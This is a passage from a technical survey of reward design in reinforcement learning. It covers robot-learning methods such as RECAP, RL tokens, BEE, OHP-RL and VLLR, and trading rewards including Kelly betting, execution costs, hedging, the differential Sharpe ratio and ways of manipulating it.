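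Later work suggests that the best way to use quality labels depends on the model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (October 2026) compared marking, weighting and filtering data in the pretraining of three robot models. Marking whole episodes by quality raised the models' average success over plain imitation by a relative 1%, 74% and 8%. In all four matched comparisons for the third model, discarding poor data worked better than marking it. The study covered only pretraining, so its results apply only indirectly to robots learning from their own practice.

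Other teams have adopted RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to humanoid robots for shops, using a different VLA model. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, combines RECAP's marks with AWR. The combination made first attempts much cleaner but helped less when the robot had already crumpled the garment.

Amin and colleagues also let the robot work for long periods. Their paper reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the company's web page gives 5:30am to 11:30pm, or 18 hours. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and assembled and labelled 59 boxes that a factory uses to package chocolates. These runs show endurance, but the timed trials are better evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

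### Success labels and separate attempts

In RECAP, raters judge each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combine these judgements into one label for success. The standard T-shirt test requires a folded shirt on the stack but has no rule about which way the collar faces. For another test, the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. They laid the shirt out in a position that often led the existing policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

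This shows that a stricter label can remove a specific fault once somebody has noticed it. It is less clear that outcome labels alone were enough, because the main text says the robot learned without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes and about 1,000 autonomous ones for this test.

The reward also treats an unending job as a series of separate attempts. In the example of the fast and careful policies, the fast one completes 0.9 jobs per 100 steps and the careful one 0.49. The fast policy therefore has almost twice the throughput, but the careful one earns a higher training reward whenever $C$ is above 1,250.

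Neither measure includes the price of a ruined item. Suppose each success earns 1 and each failure costs $K$. The average rewards per step are then:

$$\text{fast: } \frac{0.9 - 0.1K}{100} \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } \frac{0.98 - 0.02K}{200}$$

The careful policy earns more only if $K$ is above about 4.6. $K$ could easily be that high for a spilled coffee that stops the machine, but probably not for a crumpled sheet of cardboard. A factory could use this calculation to choose $C$, although it would also need to include the time people spend resetting the robot between attempts.

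### Practising only the hardest seconds

RECAP retrains a model with billions of parameters after each batch of practice. Physical Intelligence later developed a faster method for short, delicate movements. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the VLA model unchanged and compress its internal signals into a short vector, the RL token. A small policy network receives this vector and the VLA's planned movement $\tilde a$, and learns an edited movement $a$ that maximises:

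$$Q(x, a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the return in situation $x$, and the second term keeps the edit close to the original plan. Removing that term hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method.

The tests covered driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task lasts 30 to 120 seconds, but the small policy practises mainly on the 5 to 20 seconds that need the most precision. An operator decides when the small policy takes over, then labels the result. On the hardest part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. For the Ethernet cable, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the median insertion took 66 steps after training, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for human operators. That training used 15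 minutes of robot data, or about two hours including resets and other overhead. The robot also learned to press and wiggle the connector, which nobody had demonstrated.

The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so there is no failure penalty to set, and the discount factor determines the tradeoff between speed and reliability. For the same fast and careful policies, the discounted returns are roughly $0.9\,\gamma^{100}$ and $0.98\,\gamma^{200}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these are 0.33 and 0.13, so the fast policy has the higher return. The careful policy has the higher return only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.99915. A designer who chooses $\gamma$ only to make learning stable may therefore also be affecting how often the robot fails.

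Xu and colleagues found that task length matters even within these short phases. Two methods that choose one action at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task, because a single reward at the end had to influence the critic's estimates hundreds of steps earlier. The RL token policy chooses ten actions at once, which turns 1,000 steps into 100 decisions. RECAP instead trains its critic directly on the number of steps that remained in each recording, so information about the outcome does not have to pass back one step at a time.

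Success rates were lower when the robot had to do the whole screw or zip-tie task, because a poor grasp earlier made the delicate part harder. RL tokens still improved success by 40% on the screw task and 60% on the zip-tie task.

### Corrections of uneven quality

RECAP labels every correction as positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. If an operator takes over and hesitates for two seconds, the robot learns to treat 100 wasted steps as good actions.

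Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured how consistently people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger. The spread of the corrections was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. Several positions of a joint may work equally well, so variable corrections aren't necessarily bad, but it makes little sense to copy any one of them exactly.

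BEE therefore learns to predict both the average correction and its spread for each joint. It penalises the policy for departing from the average, dividing the squared difference by the squared spread. A joint with three times the spread gets one ninth of the penalty for the same departure, which leaves reinforcement learning more freedom to improve that joint's movement. On three real tasks and one simulated task, the average success rates were 91.2% for BEE, 57.5% for RL tokens and 38.8% for the model before practice.

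These figures probably understate what RL tokens can do. Zhao and colleagues allowed 70 practice attempts on each real task, plus about 20 recorded correction episodes, while Xu and colleagues had used 400 to 1,000 attempts. On the phone charger task, RL tokens reached 58.3% within Zhao and colleagues' limit and 96.7% with roughly three times as much data. The evidence for BEE's advantage is therefore strongest when robot time is scarce.

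Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a correction as a preference. When a person takes over, the system records the person's action $a_p$ as better than the action $a_w$ that the robot was about to take. It then updates the policy to lower this quantity, where $\tilde a$ is the policy's current action in the same situation:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big)$$

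This moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate $\beta(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the preference's weight in state $s$. Its training target depends on how much higher the critic rates the person's action than the policy's current one. The method trains the gate towards zero where nobody intervened. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues at the same time, with a reward of 1 for success.

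The researchers tested the method on a real arm against several other ways of using corrections:

| Use of corrections | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (HG-DAgger) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Ordinary experience for the critic (HIL-SERL) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Partial imitation (SiLRI) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Preferences (OHP-RL) | 100% | 70% | 68% |

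The preferences also contained information that the reward lacked. The reward counted only whether the bell was pressed, so a robot trained without the preferences tended to move sideways near the bell, which risks tipping it over. With preferences but no reinforcement learning from the success reward, the robot pressed the bell correctly only 34% of the time.

On the sandbag task, OHP-RL and partial imitation were almost equal when operators moved the arm close to the right path. Mo and colleagues then had operators only move the arm away from danger. Success fell from 66% to 30% with partial imitation, but only from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL's preferences. This supports treating a rescue as evidence about what to avoid rather than as an example to copy. The gate is less convincing. Its target is still 0.5 when the critic rates the policy's action and the person's action equally, so the pull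 towards the person's action continues even then.

*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) likewise uses corrections to train the critic instead of copying them. In its tests on mobile robots with arms, people controlled about 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

### Rewards from estimated progress

Mo and colleagues report that learning gets harder as tasks get longer, although their successful attempts lasted only two to eight seconds on average. A success label for a ten-minute task provides even less guidance, because a robot that fails at the last fold gets the same label as one that never picks up the cardboard. One remedy is to have an AI model watch the robot and estimate its progress.

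Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, propose such a method, VLLR. A language model splits an instruction such as "locate a mug and pick up that mug" into subgoals. A vision-language model then looks at the robot's camera images and estimates progress $p_t$ from 0 to 1. The reward is the increase in the highest estimate so far:

$$R_t = \max(p_1, \dots, p_{t+1}) - \max(p_1, \dots, p_t)$$

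The robot receives reward only when its estimated progress reaches a new maximum, so it cannot gain more by repeatedly approaching the mug and backing away, as the simulated bicycle did with its goal. But one estimate that is too high can block later rewards. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, perhaps because the model mistakes a vase for the mug, real progress brings no reward until the estimate exceeds 0.9. VLLR therefore compares each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discards isolated jumps. An error that lasts for many steps could still get through.

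Asking a vision-language model about every step is slow and expensive, so VLLR does this for only the first 200,000 steps of up to 50 million. These rewards give the critic a starting point. After that, the robot gets 10 points for completing the task and a small reward at each step for self-certainty, which measures how strongly the policy favours some actions over others:

$$R_{\text{certainty}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|} \log\big(|A|\,\pi(i)\big)$$

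$|A|$ is the number of possible actions, here 20, and $\pi(i)$ is the probability of action $i$. The reward is zero if all actions are equally likely. If one action has a probability of 81% and the others 1% each, the reward is 1.39, or 0.14 after VLLR's weighting. Over 72 such steps, without discounting, the robot earns as much for being certain as for completing the task. This is risky because a robot can be certain but wrong, and a longer attempt gives it more steps to earn the reward. Yong and colleagues found that too much weight on certainty made performance collapse.

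With the chosen weight, VLLR improved success in simulated homes. The comparison below is with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same starting policy with a success reward alone:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Success reward only | VLLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Find and pick up an object | 14.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
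| Visit every room | 40.5% | 60.9% | 68.3% |

The largest total gain is 57 percentage points, on finding and picking up an object, but the success reward alone accounts for 51 of them. The progress estimates mainly helped the robot finish in fewer steps. VLLR gained more on one task absent from the original training, finding an object by its use (such as something to sit on), where success rose from 79.7% to 90.1%. Yong and colleagues have not tested VLLR on a physical robot or with continuous movements.

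A more cautious approach is to reward only subtasks that the system can verify. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) reward a completed subtask only if the robot has already completed the ones it depends on, and they scale the reward by how quickly the robot is progressing. This did better than the other reinforcement learning methods they tested on two benchmarks of long household tasks.

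*ReCoVLA* (2026) rewards progress in recovering from errors. A vision-language model identifies what has gone wrong and selects suitable reward terms for the recovery, and a small policy then learns to correct the main model's actions. Average success on three simulated tasks rose from 36.7% to 66.7%. In physical tests, the method had the highest success rate on all three tasks.

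## Rewards for trading, execution and hedging

Profit is easy to measure, but the designer of a trading agent still has to decide how to turn gains and losses into a reward. The usual choice depends on whether the agent manages a portfolio, executes a large order or hedges.

### Expected wealth and log wealth

The simplest reward for a portfolio agent is the profit it makes in each period. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, a paper from the late 1990s, distinguish two cases. If the agent always trades the same amount, such as one futures contract, its profits add up. If it reinvests what it earns, its returns multiply:

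$$W_T = W_0\,(1+R_1)(1+R_2)\cdots(1+R_T)$$

$W_T$ is wealth after $T$ periods and $R_t$ is the return in period $t$ after trading costs. Expected wealth is a poor long-run objective for an agent that reinvests.

Suppose an agent can repeatedly stake any share $f$ of its wealth on an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time. Each bet multiplies its expected wealth by $1 + 0.2f$, so the agent maximises expected wealth by staking everything. It then goes broke at the first loss, and its chance of surviving ten bets is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Its expected wealth after ten bets is still 6.2 times the starting amount, because it has 1,024 times that amount if it wins all ten.

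Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so $\ln(1+R_t)$ can serve as the reward for each step. Its expected value in this game is:

$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f)$$

For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, long-run growth is highest when the fraction of wealth staked, $f$, satisfies $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$. This gives a stake of 20% and growth of about 2% per bet. John Kelly of Bell Labs published this rule for choosing stakes in 1956.

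| Share staked | Expected wealth after ten bets | Median wealth after ten bets | Average log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | −∞ |

The last column is an average reward in the sense used for continuing tasks. Over a long enough run of bets, almost every bettor's growth rate approaches $g(f)$. Average log growth therefore describes what a single investor can expect in the long run, while expected wealth is an average over many investors, most of whom may be broke.

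Maximizing log wealth still involves substantial risk. A bettor who keeps staking 20% of their wealth has a 40–50% chance of falling to half the starting amount at some point. The best stake also depends heavily on the chance of winning. If the true chance is 55%, staking 20% produces no growth. Some investors would want less risk than log wealth implies even if they knew the chance of winning exactly.

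### Executing a large order

An execution agent has to buy or sell a fixed amount. Halperin and colleagues give the example of selling 100,000 shares within an hour. The usual measure of success is implementation shortfall, which compares the proceeds with what the shares were worth when the order arrived. If the agent sells $x_t$ shares at price $p_t$ and the arrival price was $p_0$, the reward for that step is:

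$$r_t = x_t\,(p_t - p_0)$$

When the agent must sell everything, subtracting the arrival price $p_0$ does not change the best policy, because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount. It makes rewards comparable between a $20 share and a $500 share. If the agent may leave shares unsold, the reward must also include the cost of selling the remainder. Otherwise the agent could avoid any negative reward by selling only when the price is above $p_0$.

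Large orders push the price against the seller. In a framework that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2001, the seller weighs this impact against the risk of waiting, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda\,\text{Var}[C]$$

where $C$ is the total cost and $\lambda$ sets how much the seller dislikes risk. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, split the cost of a trade into three parts. The first is half the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices. The second is a lasting shift in the price. The third is a temporary cost of demanding many shares at once:

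$$C_{\text{temp}} = \beta\,\sigma\,\frac{x}{V}\,x\,P$$

Here $x$ is the number of shares in the trade, $V$ the average daily volume, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $P$ the price and $\beta$ a constant. Doubling the trade quadruples this cost, so splitting an order reduces the total. Splitting does not change the cost of the spread, or the cost of the lasting price shift if that shift is proportional to the size of the trade and never fades.

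For example, suppose an agent has to sell 200,000 shares at $50, which is half of a typical day's volume, and that the daily volatility is 2% and $\beta = 1$. It sells equal amounts at the start of each day:

| Days | Expected temporary cost | Standard deviation of cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] + \lambda\,\text{Var}[C]$, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 60,000 |
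| 3 | $33,000 | $149,000 | 56,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $219,000 | 68,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $338,000 | 124,000 |

Selling over three days is best here. If $\lambda$ is ten times smaller, nine days is best, and if it is ten times larger, it is best to sell everything at once. The optimal schedule improves on selling equal amounts by selling more at the beginning, because only unsold shares carry risk.

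Halperin and colleagues' version of the reward is the price received minus penalties for market impact and for the risk of unsold shares. If the price received already reflects the agent's own impact, as it does in a real sale, the separate penalty counts that impact twice, so a designer using this reward should check how the price is defined.

The cost model in a simulator is effectively part of the reward. Abbade and Costa trained agents to trade the stocks in the NASDAQ 100 index, first with a flat fee of 0.1% and then with the Almgren-Chriss costs. With the flat fee, an agent that used the TD3 algorithm with default settings traded 19% of its portfolio a day. With the more realistic costs it traded 1%. Its return on later data fell from 22% to 18%, but its volatility also fell, from 17% to 12%. (Its reported trading costs fell by 96%, but each figure uses its own cost model, so the change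 in trading volume is a fairer comparison.)

The effect on returns was less consistent. After tuning, PPO's return fell from 34% to 25% with the realistic costs, while TD3's rose from 24% to 30%. These results come from a single period of market history, so differences of this size could easily be luck.

### Hedging

Suppose a bank sells a call option, which gives a customer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The bank loses money if the share rises far enough, so it hedges by buying some of the shares and adjusting the amount as the price moves. If nobody can predict the share price, these trades add nothing to the bank's expected profit, and the bank pays a fee on each one. An agent rewarded for expected profit would therefore learn not to hedge.

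The reward for a hedging agent has to include risk. One common choice is expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. With 1,000 simulated outcomes and a level of 5%, it is the average of the 50 largest losses. An older measure, value at risk, is the loss that only 5% of outcomes exceed. It does not reflect how much larger those losses are, so an agent could improve it by accepting a 1% chance of a huge loss.

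Expected shortfall depends on the whole distribution of final results, so it does not split naturally into rewards for each step. Deep hedging, which Halperin and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Buehler and others, avoids splitting it. A neural network takes in the market state and outputs the hedge size. The method runs this network along many simulated price paths, calculates the final profit or loss on each, and computes the risk measure from all of them. It then adjusts the network by working backwards through the simulated trades. Using a different risk measure requires changing only the formula applied to the final profits and losses.

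The method needs no critic, but it needs many simulated paths because, with expected shortfall at 5%, only one path in 20 directly affects each update. The simulator must also produce realistic crashes, since the worst paths determine what the network learns.

Market makers, which profit from the spread between the prices at which they offer to buy and sell, also need a reward that accounts for risk. Halperin and colleagues describe a reward that increases with the spread earned and penalises both large holdings and losses to better-informed traders.

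### The differential Sharpe ratio

Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of those returns. The ratio is calculated over a whole period, so it is awkward to use as a reward for each step. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) therefore trains on discounted daily returns as a looser version of its stated goal, the Sharpe ratio.

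Moody and Saffell instead reward the agent for the effect of its latest return on the ratio. Their method keeps running averages of the return and the squared return:

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})$$

The decay rate $\eta$ sets how quickly old returns lose influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses about 1/252 for daily data, since a year has about 252 trading days. The running Sharpe ratio is $S_t = A_t / \sqrt{B_t - A_t^2}$. If $\eta$ were zero, the latest return would have no effect on it. The differential Sharpe ratio is the rate at which $S_t$ changes as $\eta$ rises from zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) prints it in this form:

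$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}\,\Delta A_t - \tfrac{1}{2} A_{t-1}\,\Delta B_t}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\Delta A_t = R_t - A_{t-1}$ and $\Delta B_t = R_t^2 - B_{t-1}$. The formula is easier to interpret with $z_t$, the number of standard deviations by which the return is above its running average:

$$D_t = z_t - \frac{S_{t-1}}{2}\,(z_t^2 - 1)$$

The first term rewards above-average returns. The second is a charge for unusual returns in either direction, and it grows with the current Sharpe ratio. For a fund with an average monthly return of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%, the ratio is 0.5 and the rewards are:

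| This month's return | $z_t$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −3% | −2 | −2.75 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 4.5 | −0.31 |

The reward peaks at a return of 5% and then declines, so this fund would get a negative reward for gaining 10%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* also tests a differential ratio based on downside deviation, which measures risk from losses alone and so does not penalize large gains.

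The reward depends on $A$ and $B$, so the agent should be able to observe them. Otherwise the same action in what looks like the same state could earn quite different rewards.

The differential Sharpe ratio $D_t$ is a poor reward for an average-reward algorithm. Each $\eta D_t$ is approximately the change in the Sharpe ratio at that step, so the undiscounted sum telescopes to roughly the final ratio minus the initial one, much like potential-based shaping. Dividing this difference by the number of steps gives an average that approaches zero as the number of steps grows, for any steady policy, good or bad. The reward works better with discounting because the total is then a weighted average of future Sharpe ratios, up to a constant. Moody and Saffell avoid the problem by using only the immediate reward and adjusting the policy in the direction that would have increased it.

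A small change to the formula can reverse the agent's incentive. Abbade and Costa's version omits the part that comes from the "−1", which is equivalent to subtracting $S_{t-1}/2$ from every reward. With $\eta = 1/252$, a higher Sharpe ratio still gives a higher discounted total when $\gamma = 0.99$, but a lower one when $\gamma = 0.999$.

Moody and Saffell tested their method on monthly data from 1970 to 1994. Each year they retrained the agent on the previous 20 years of data, and it then took positions in the S&P 500 index or Treasury bills, with a trading cost of 0.5%. A majority vote of 30 agents had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a vote of Q-learning agents and 0.34 for holding the index. No agent in this test was trained on profit, so the test does not show whether using the differential Sharpe ratio as the reward helped. *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic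 FX Trading* (2021) notes that related work by Moody's group compared the two rewards and found more consistent results with the differential Sharpe ratio.

### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

An agent can increase its Sharpe ratio without making better investments. Suppose a strategy earns about 1% a month above the interest rate in 99 months out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and loses 30% in the other month. Over a period without the loss, its monthly Sharpe ratio is about 2. Its true average is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.69% a month, and the rare loss raises the standard deviation to about 3.1%, so its true monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.22.

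The chance that a 36-month record contains no such loss is $0.99^{36}$, or 70%, and the measured ratio is then close to 2. If the record contains one loss, the ratio is about 0.03. A three-year record is therefore likely to greatly overstate or understate the true ratio.

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) provides a yardstick for such figures. The paper describes a hypothetical analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the next year. With US data from 1981 to 1999, a fund that followed these forecasts in every industry would have had an annual Sharpe ratio of 4.26. A monthly ratio of 2 corresponds to an annual ratio of nearly 7. The fund's ratio was lower because its gains, though never negative, varied from year to year.

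This suggests that a manager can raise the ratio by giving up the largest gains in exchange for steady income. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out how a manager with no forecasting skill could do this with options. In one of their examples, a stock index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, with an interest rate of 5%. Selling call options on most of the holding raises the ratio to 0.731. Also selling put options, which pay the buyer when the index falls, raises it to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. The resulting portfolio earns a regular income but takes large losses in a crash. These are true ratios rather than lucky samples, so a longer record would not reveal the manager's lack of skill.

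The manager can also exploit past results. Goetzmann and colleagues find that, after a run of losses, the best way to improve the ratio for the whole period is to borrow heavily and take more risk. A reinforcement learning agent could learn the same behaviour if its reward depends on its past results.

Goetzmann and colleagues also retell a newspaper account of a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that advertised the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. The fund appears to have relied partly on selling put options on stock indices. Its manager reportedly guaranteed profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and said the fund could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

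Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, report that such tactics can substantially improve popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also describe a measure that resists manipulation under certain conditions. It resembles the average of a power utility function over the history of returns. A standard form of that function is:

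$$u(r) = \frac{(1+r)^{1-\rho} - 1}{1-\rho}$$

A higher $\rho$ means more aversion to risk, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 the function becomes log growth, $\ln(1+r)$. Such a utility can serve directly as the reward for each step because it does not depend on earlier returns and never falls when the return rises.

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, average log growth also responds to borrowing. If the crash-prone strategy borrows enough to multiply its positions by 3.4, its average excess return and standard deviation grow in the same proportion, so its Sharpe ratio stays at 0.22. But the fund then loses 102% in the bad month and goes bankrupt. Average log growth would rule out this much borrowing.

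Measures calculated from past returns cannot reflect a crash that has not happened yet. In a record without the crash, the strategy's average log growth is about 1% a month, while the true figure is 0.63%. Its expected shortfall at the 5% level is close to zero, while the true figure is about 6%. A better reward removes the incentive to manipulate the formula, but the agent still needs training data that include the rare losses.

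### Why mean-variance plans change

Another popular objective is the expected total gain minus a penalty for its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[W] - \lambda\,\text{Var}[W]$$

A plan that is optimal under this objective when the agent makes it may stop being optimal later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose a fund will first gain or lose 10 points with equal probability. The agent can then accept or decline a further bet that gains 6 or loses 2, also with equal probability. The bet has a mean of 2 and a variance of 16. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the possible plans have these scores at the outset:

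| Plan | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 100 | −10.0 |
| Always bet | 2 | 116 | −9.6 |
| Bet only after a gain | 1 | 129 | −11.9 |
| Bet only after a loss | 1 | 89 | −7.9 |

The best plan is to bet only after a loss, because this narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes. But if the fund gains 10 points, that gain is then certain, so the agent compares only what can still happen. Betting scores 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.4 and declining scores 0, so the agent bets, contrary to its plan.

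The cause is that the total variance has two parts:

$$\text{Var}[W] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}[W \mid s]\big] + \text{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[W \mid s]\big]$$

The first part is the average uncertainty that remains once the agent reaches state $s$. The second is the uncertainty about which state it will reach, which drops out of the agent's calculations when it gets there. Ordinary critics rely on the assumption that the best plan from today includes the best plan from tomorrow, so they cannot simply learn this objective as if it were a sum of rewards.

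One solution is to penalise the variance of each step separately. The agent then bets in both cases, as it would have planned to from the start. But this changes the objective, and the agent scores −9.6 instead of −7.9 under the original one. Another solution is to choose a policy for the whole period and keep to it. The policy must be able to take past gains and losses into account, since the best action depends on them.

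Deep hedging takes the second approach, and expected shortfall can cause the same kind of disagreement as variance. A bank that retrains its hedging network halfway through an option's life may therefore get a different hedge from the one it first planned, even with the same simulator. Log wealth avoids this problem because the log of final wealth is the log of current wealth plus the sum of future log returns, so past results add the same constant to every strategy.

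### Tests of composite rewards

Designers often combine profit with several penalties, hoping to produce sensible trading. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, use a reward that adds up annual return, a penalty for losses, performance relative to a benchmark, and return per unit of market risk. Three of the four terms rise with the average return, so the reward may be less balanced than it looks. They report good results on individual stocks, such as a peak gain of 42% on Nvidia against 38% for the best competing strategy, but they did not remove any terms to see which ones mattered.

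Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, did run such a test. The agent traded euros against dollars once an hour, using historical data that start in 2022. The first version of its reward contained only profit after costs. Later versions added terms in stages until the seventh had all eleven, including penalties for volatility, drawdown (the fall from the account's previous peak), frequent trading and the use of borrowed money:

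| Version | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 0.41 | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 43.2% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| 7 (all terms) | 0.77 | 57.1% | 2.3% |

The full reward did best on all three measures, but results did not improve steadily across the versions leading up to it. The second version was worse than profit alone, and the sixth had almost the same Sharpe ratio as profit alone. Saidd attributes this to interactions between the terms, but chance is equally plausible because each version had only one training run. The results also come from the agents' training data, so they don't show how the agents would do in a new market.

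Some of the penalties may not have worked as intended. One was meant to discourage adding to losing positions, but the agent did this more under the full reward than under profit alone, with an average depth of 0.169 against 0.121. The full reward also counts trading costs more than once, because its profit term already subtracts them. Changing the set of available actions affected the Sharpe ratio more than any change to the reward. When Saidd reduced the ten actions to three and kept the full reward, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 2.43, although the total return fell to 33.2%.

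Bertašius (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, a bachelor's thesis, compared rewards on the same currency pair with five training runs each. The network and the algorithm stayed the same. The main results for the chosen version of each reward were:

| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Number of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in account value | 1.14 | 9.3% | 186 |
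| Adjusted for downside risk | 0.30 | 2.2% | 273 |
| Profit, risk, costs and drawdown combined | 0.96 | 6.6% | 959 |

The agent rewarded only for profit had the highest Sharpe ratio, although its reward did not explicitly include that ratio. The combined reward roughly halved the largest drawdown, which would benefit a cautious investor, but its agent made five times as many trades as the profit agent despite a penalty for trading costs. Bertašius appears to have picked the best models using the same data that produced these figures, so the results are probably too optimistic. Earlier evidence is also mixed. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (2024), a survey, cites a study in which rewards based on the Sharpe ratio did better than profit with a similar algorithm.

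Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, trained agents to move money between cash and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They tested them on 2020–2022, with five training runs each:

| Algorithm and reward | Average return | Average Sharpe ratio | Average largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 17.8% | 0.34 | 34.1% |
| PPO, variance penalty | −11.3% | −0.37 | 22.6% |
| PPO, drawdown penalty | 5.8% | 0.13 | 35.5% |
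| SAC, profit only | 19.8% | 0.86 | 4.7% |
| PPO-HRAP | 27.3% | 0.62 | 18.8% |

The PPO agent rewarded only for profit essentially learned to buy and hold the fund. Adding a variance penalty reduced its drawdown but turned its gain into a loss, and adding a drawdown penalty did not reduce the drawdown. A different algorithm, also rewarded only for profit, achieved the highest Sharpe ratio.

PPO-HRAP, Duong and Huynh's own method, had the highest return. Its reward combines profit with penalties for trading, for growing drawdowns and for departing from a target position. But the method also mixes the network's decisions with a fixed rule based on market trends and volatility. Because the rule determines 60% of each position, the result gives little evidence of how much the reward itself helped.

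The five-run averages also conflict with Duong and Huynh's main results. The main test used one of the same five random seeds, but the agent with the drawdown penalty had a largest drawdown of only 9.5%, which is impossibly low given the average and spread reported for the five runs. The profit-only SAC agent's drawdown in the main test, 34.1%, is instead too high to match its five-run results. Either the two sets of runs differed in some other way or one of them contains an error, so the ranking of these rewards is uncertain.

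## Noisy returns and imperfect market simulators

A reward can measure exactly what an investor wants and still train a bad agent. Random gains and losses may hide the effect of the agent's decisions, or the agent may learn in a simulated market that behaves differently from the real one.

### A broker game with a known answer

Wong and Campajola studied a simulated broker that serves an informed trader, who has a private signal about where the price is heading, and uninformed clients, whose orders are random. The broker also trades in the open market, and 5,000 times per game it chooses a trading speed between −100 (selling) and 100 (buying). Fast trading is expensive, but slow trading leaves the broker holding stock that the informed trader had good reason to sell.

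The broker's payoff is its final cash plus the value of its stock, minus a penalty on the square of what it still holds. To derive the reward, Wong and Campajola split the change in this payoff over one step into two parts:

$$\text{change in payoff} = r_k + Q_{k+1}\,\Delta M_k$$

$Q_{k+1}$ is the broker's stock after the step, and $\Delta M_k$ is the unpredictable part of the price move. The second term averages to zero whatever the broker does, so the researchers dropped it and used $r_k$ as the reward. Numerical checks confirmed the formula, and finer time steps barely changed the best action.

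Without random client orders, one PPO agent came close to the solution, with a typical error of 5.5 in its trading speed. With random orders, the error rose to about 20, and the agent made the large loss described earlier. The network trained to copy the solution in the simpler game had an error of about 2. The agents facing random orders also explored much less widely at first, with speeds that varied by about 1 instead of 20, so the orders may not be the only cause of the larger error.

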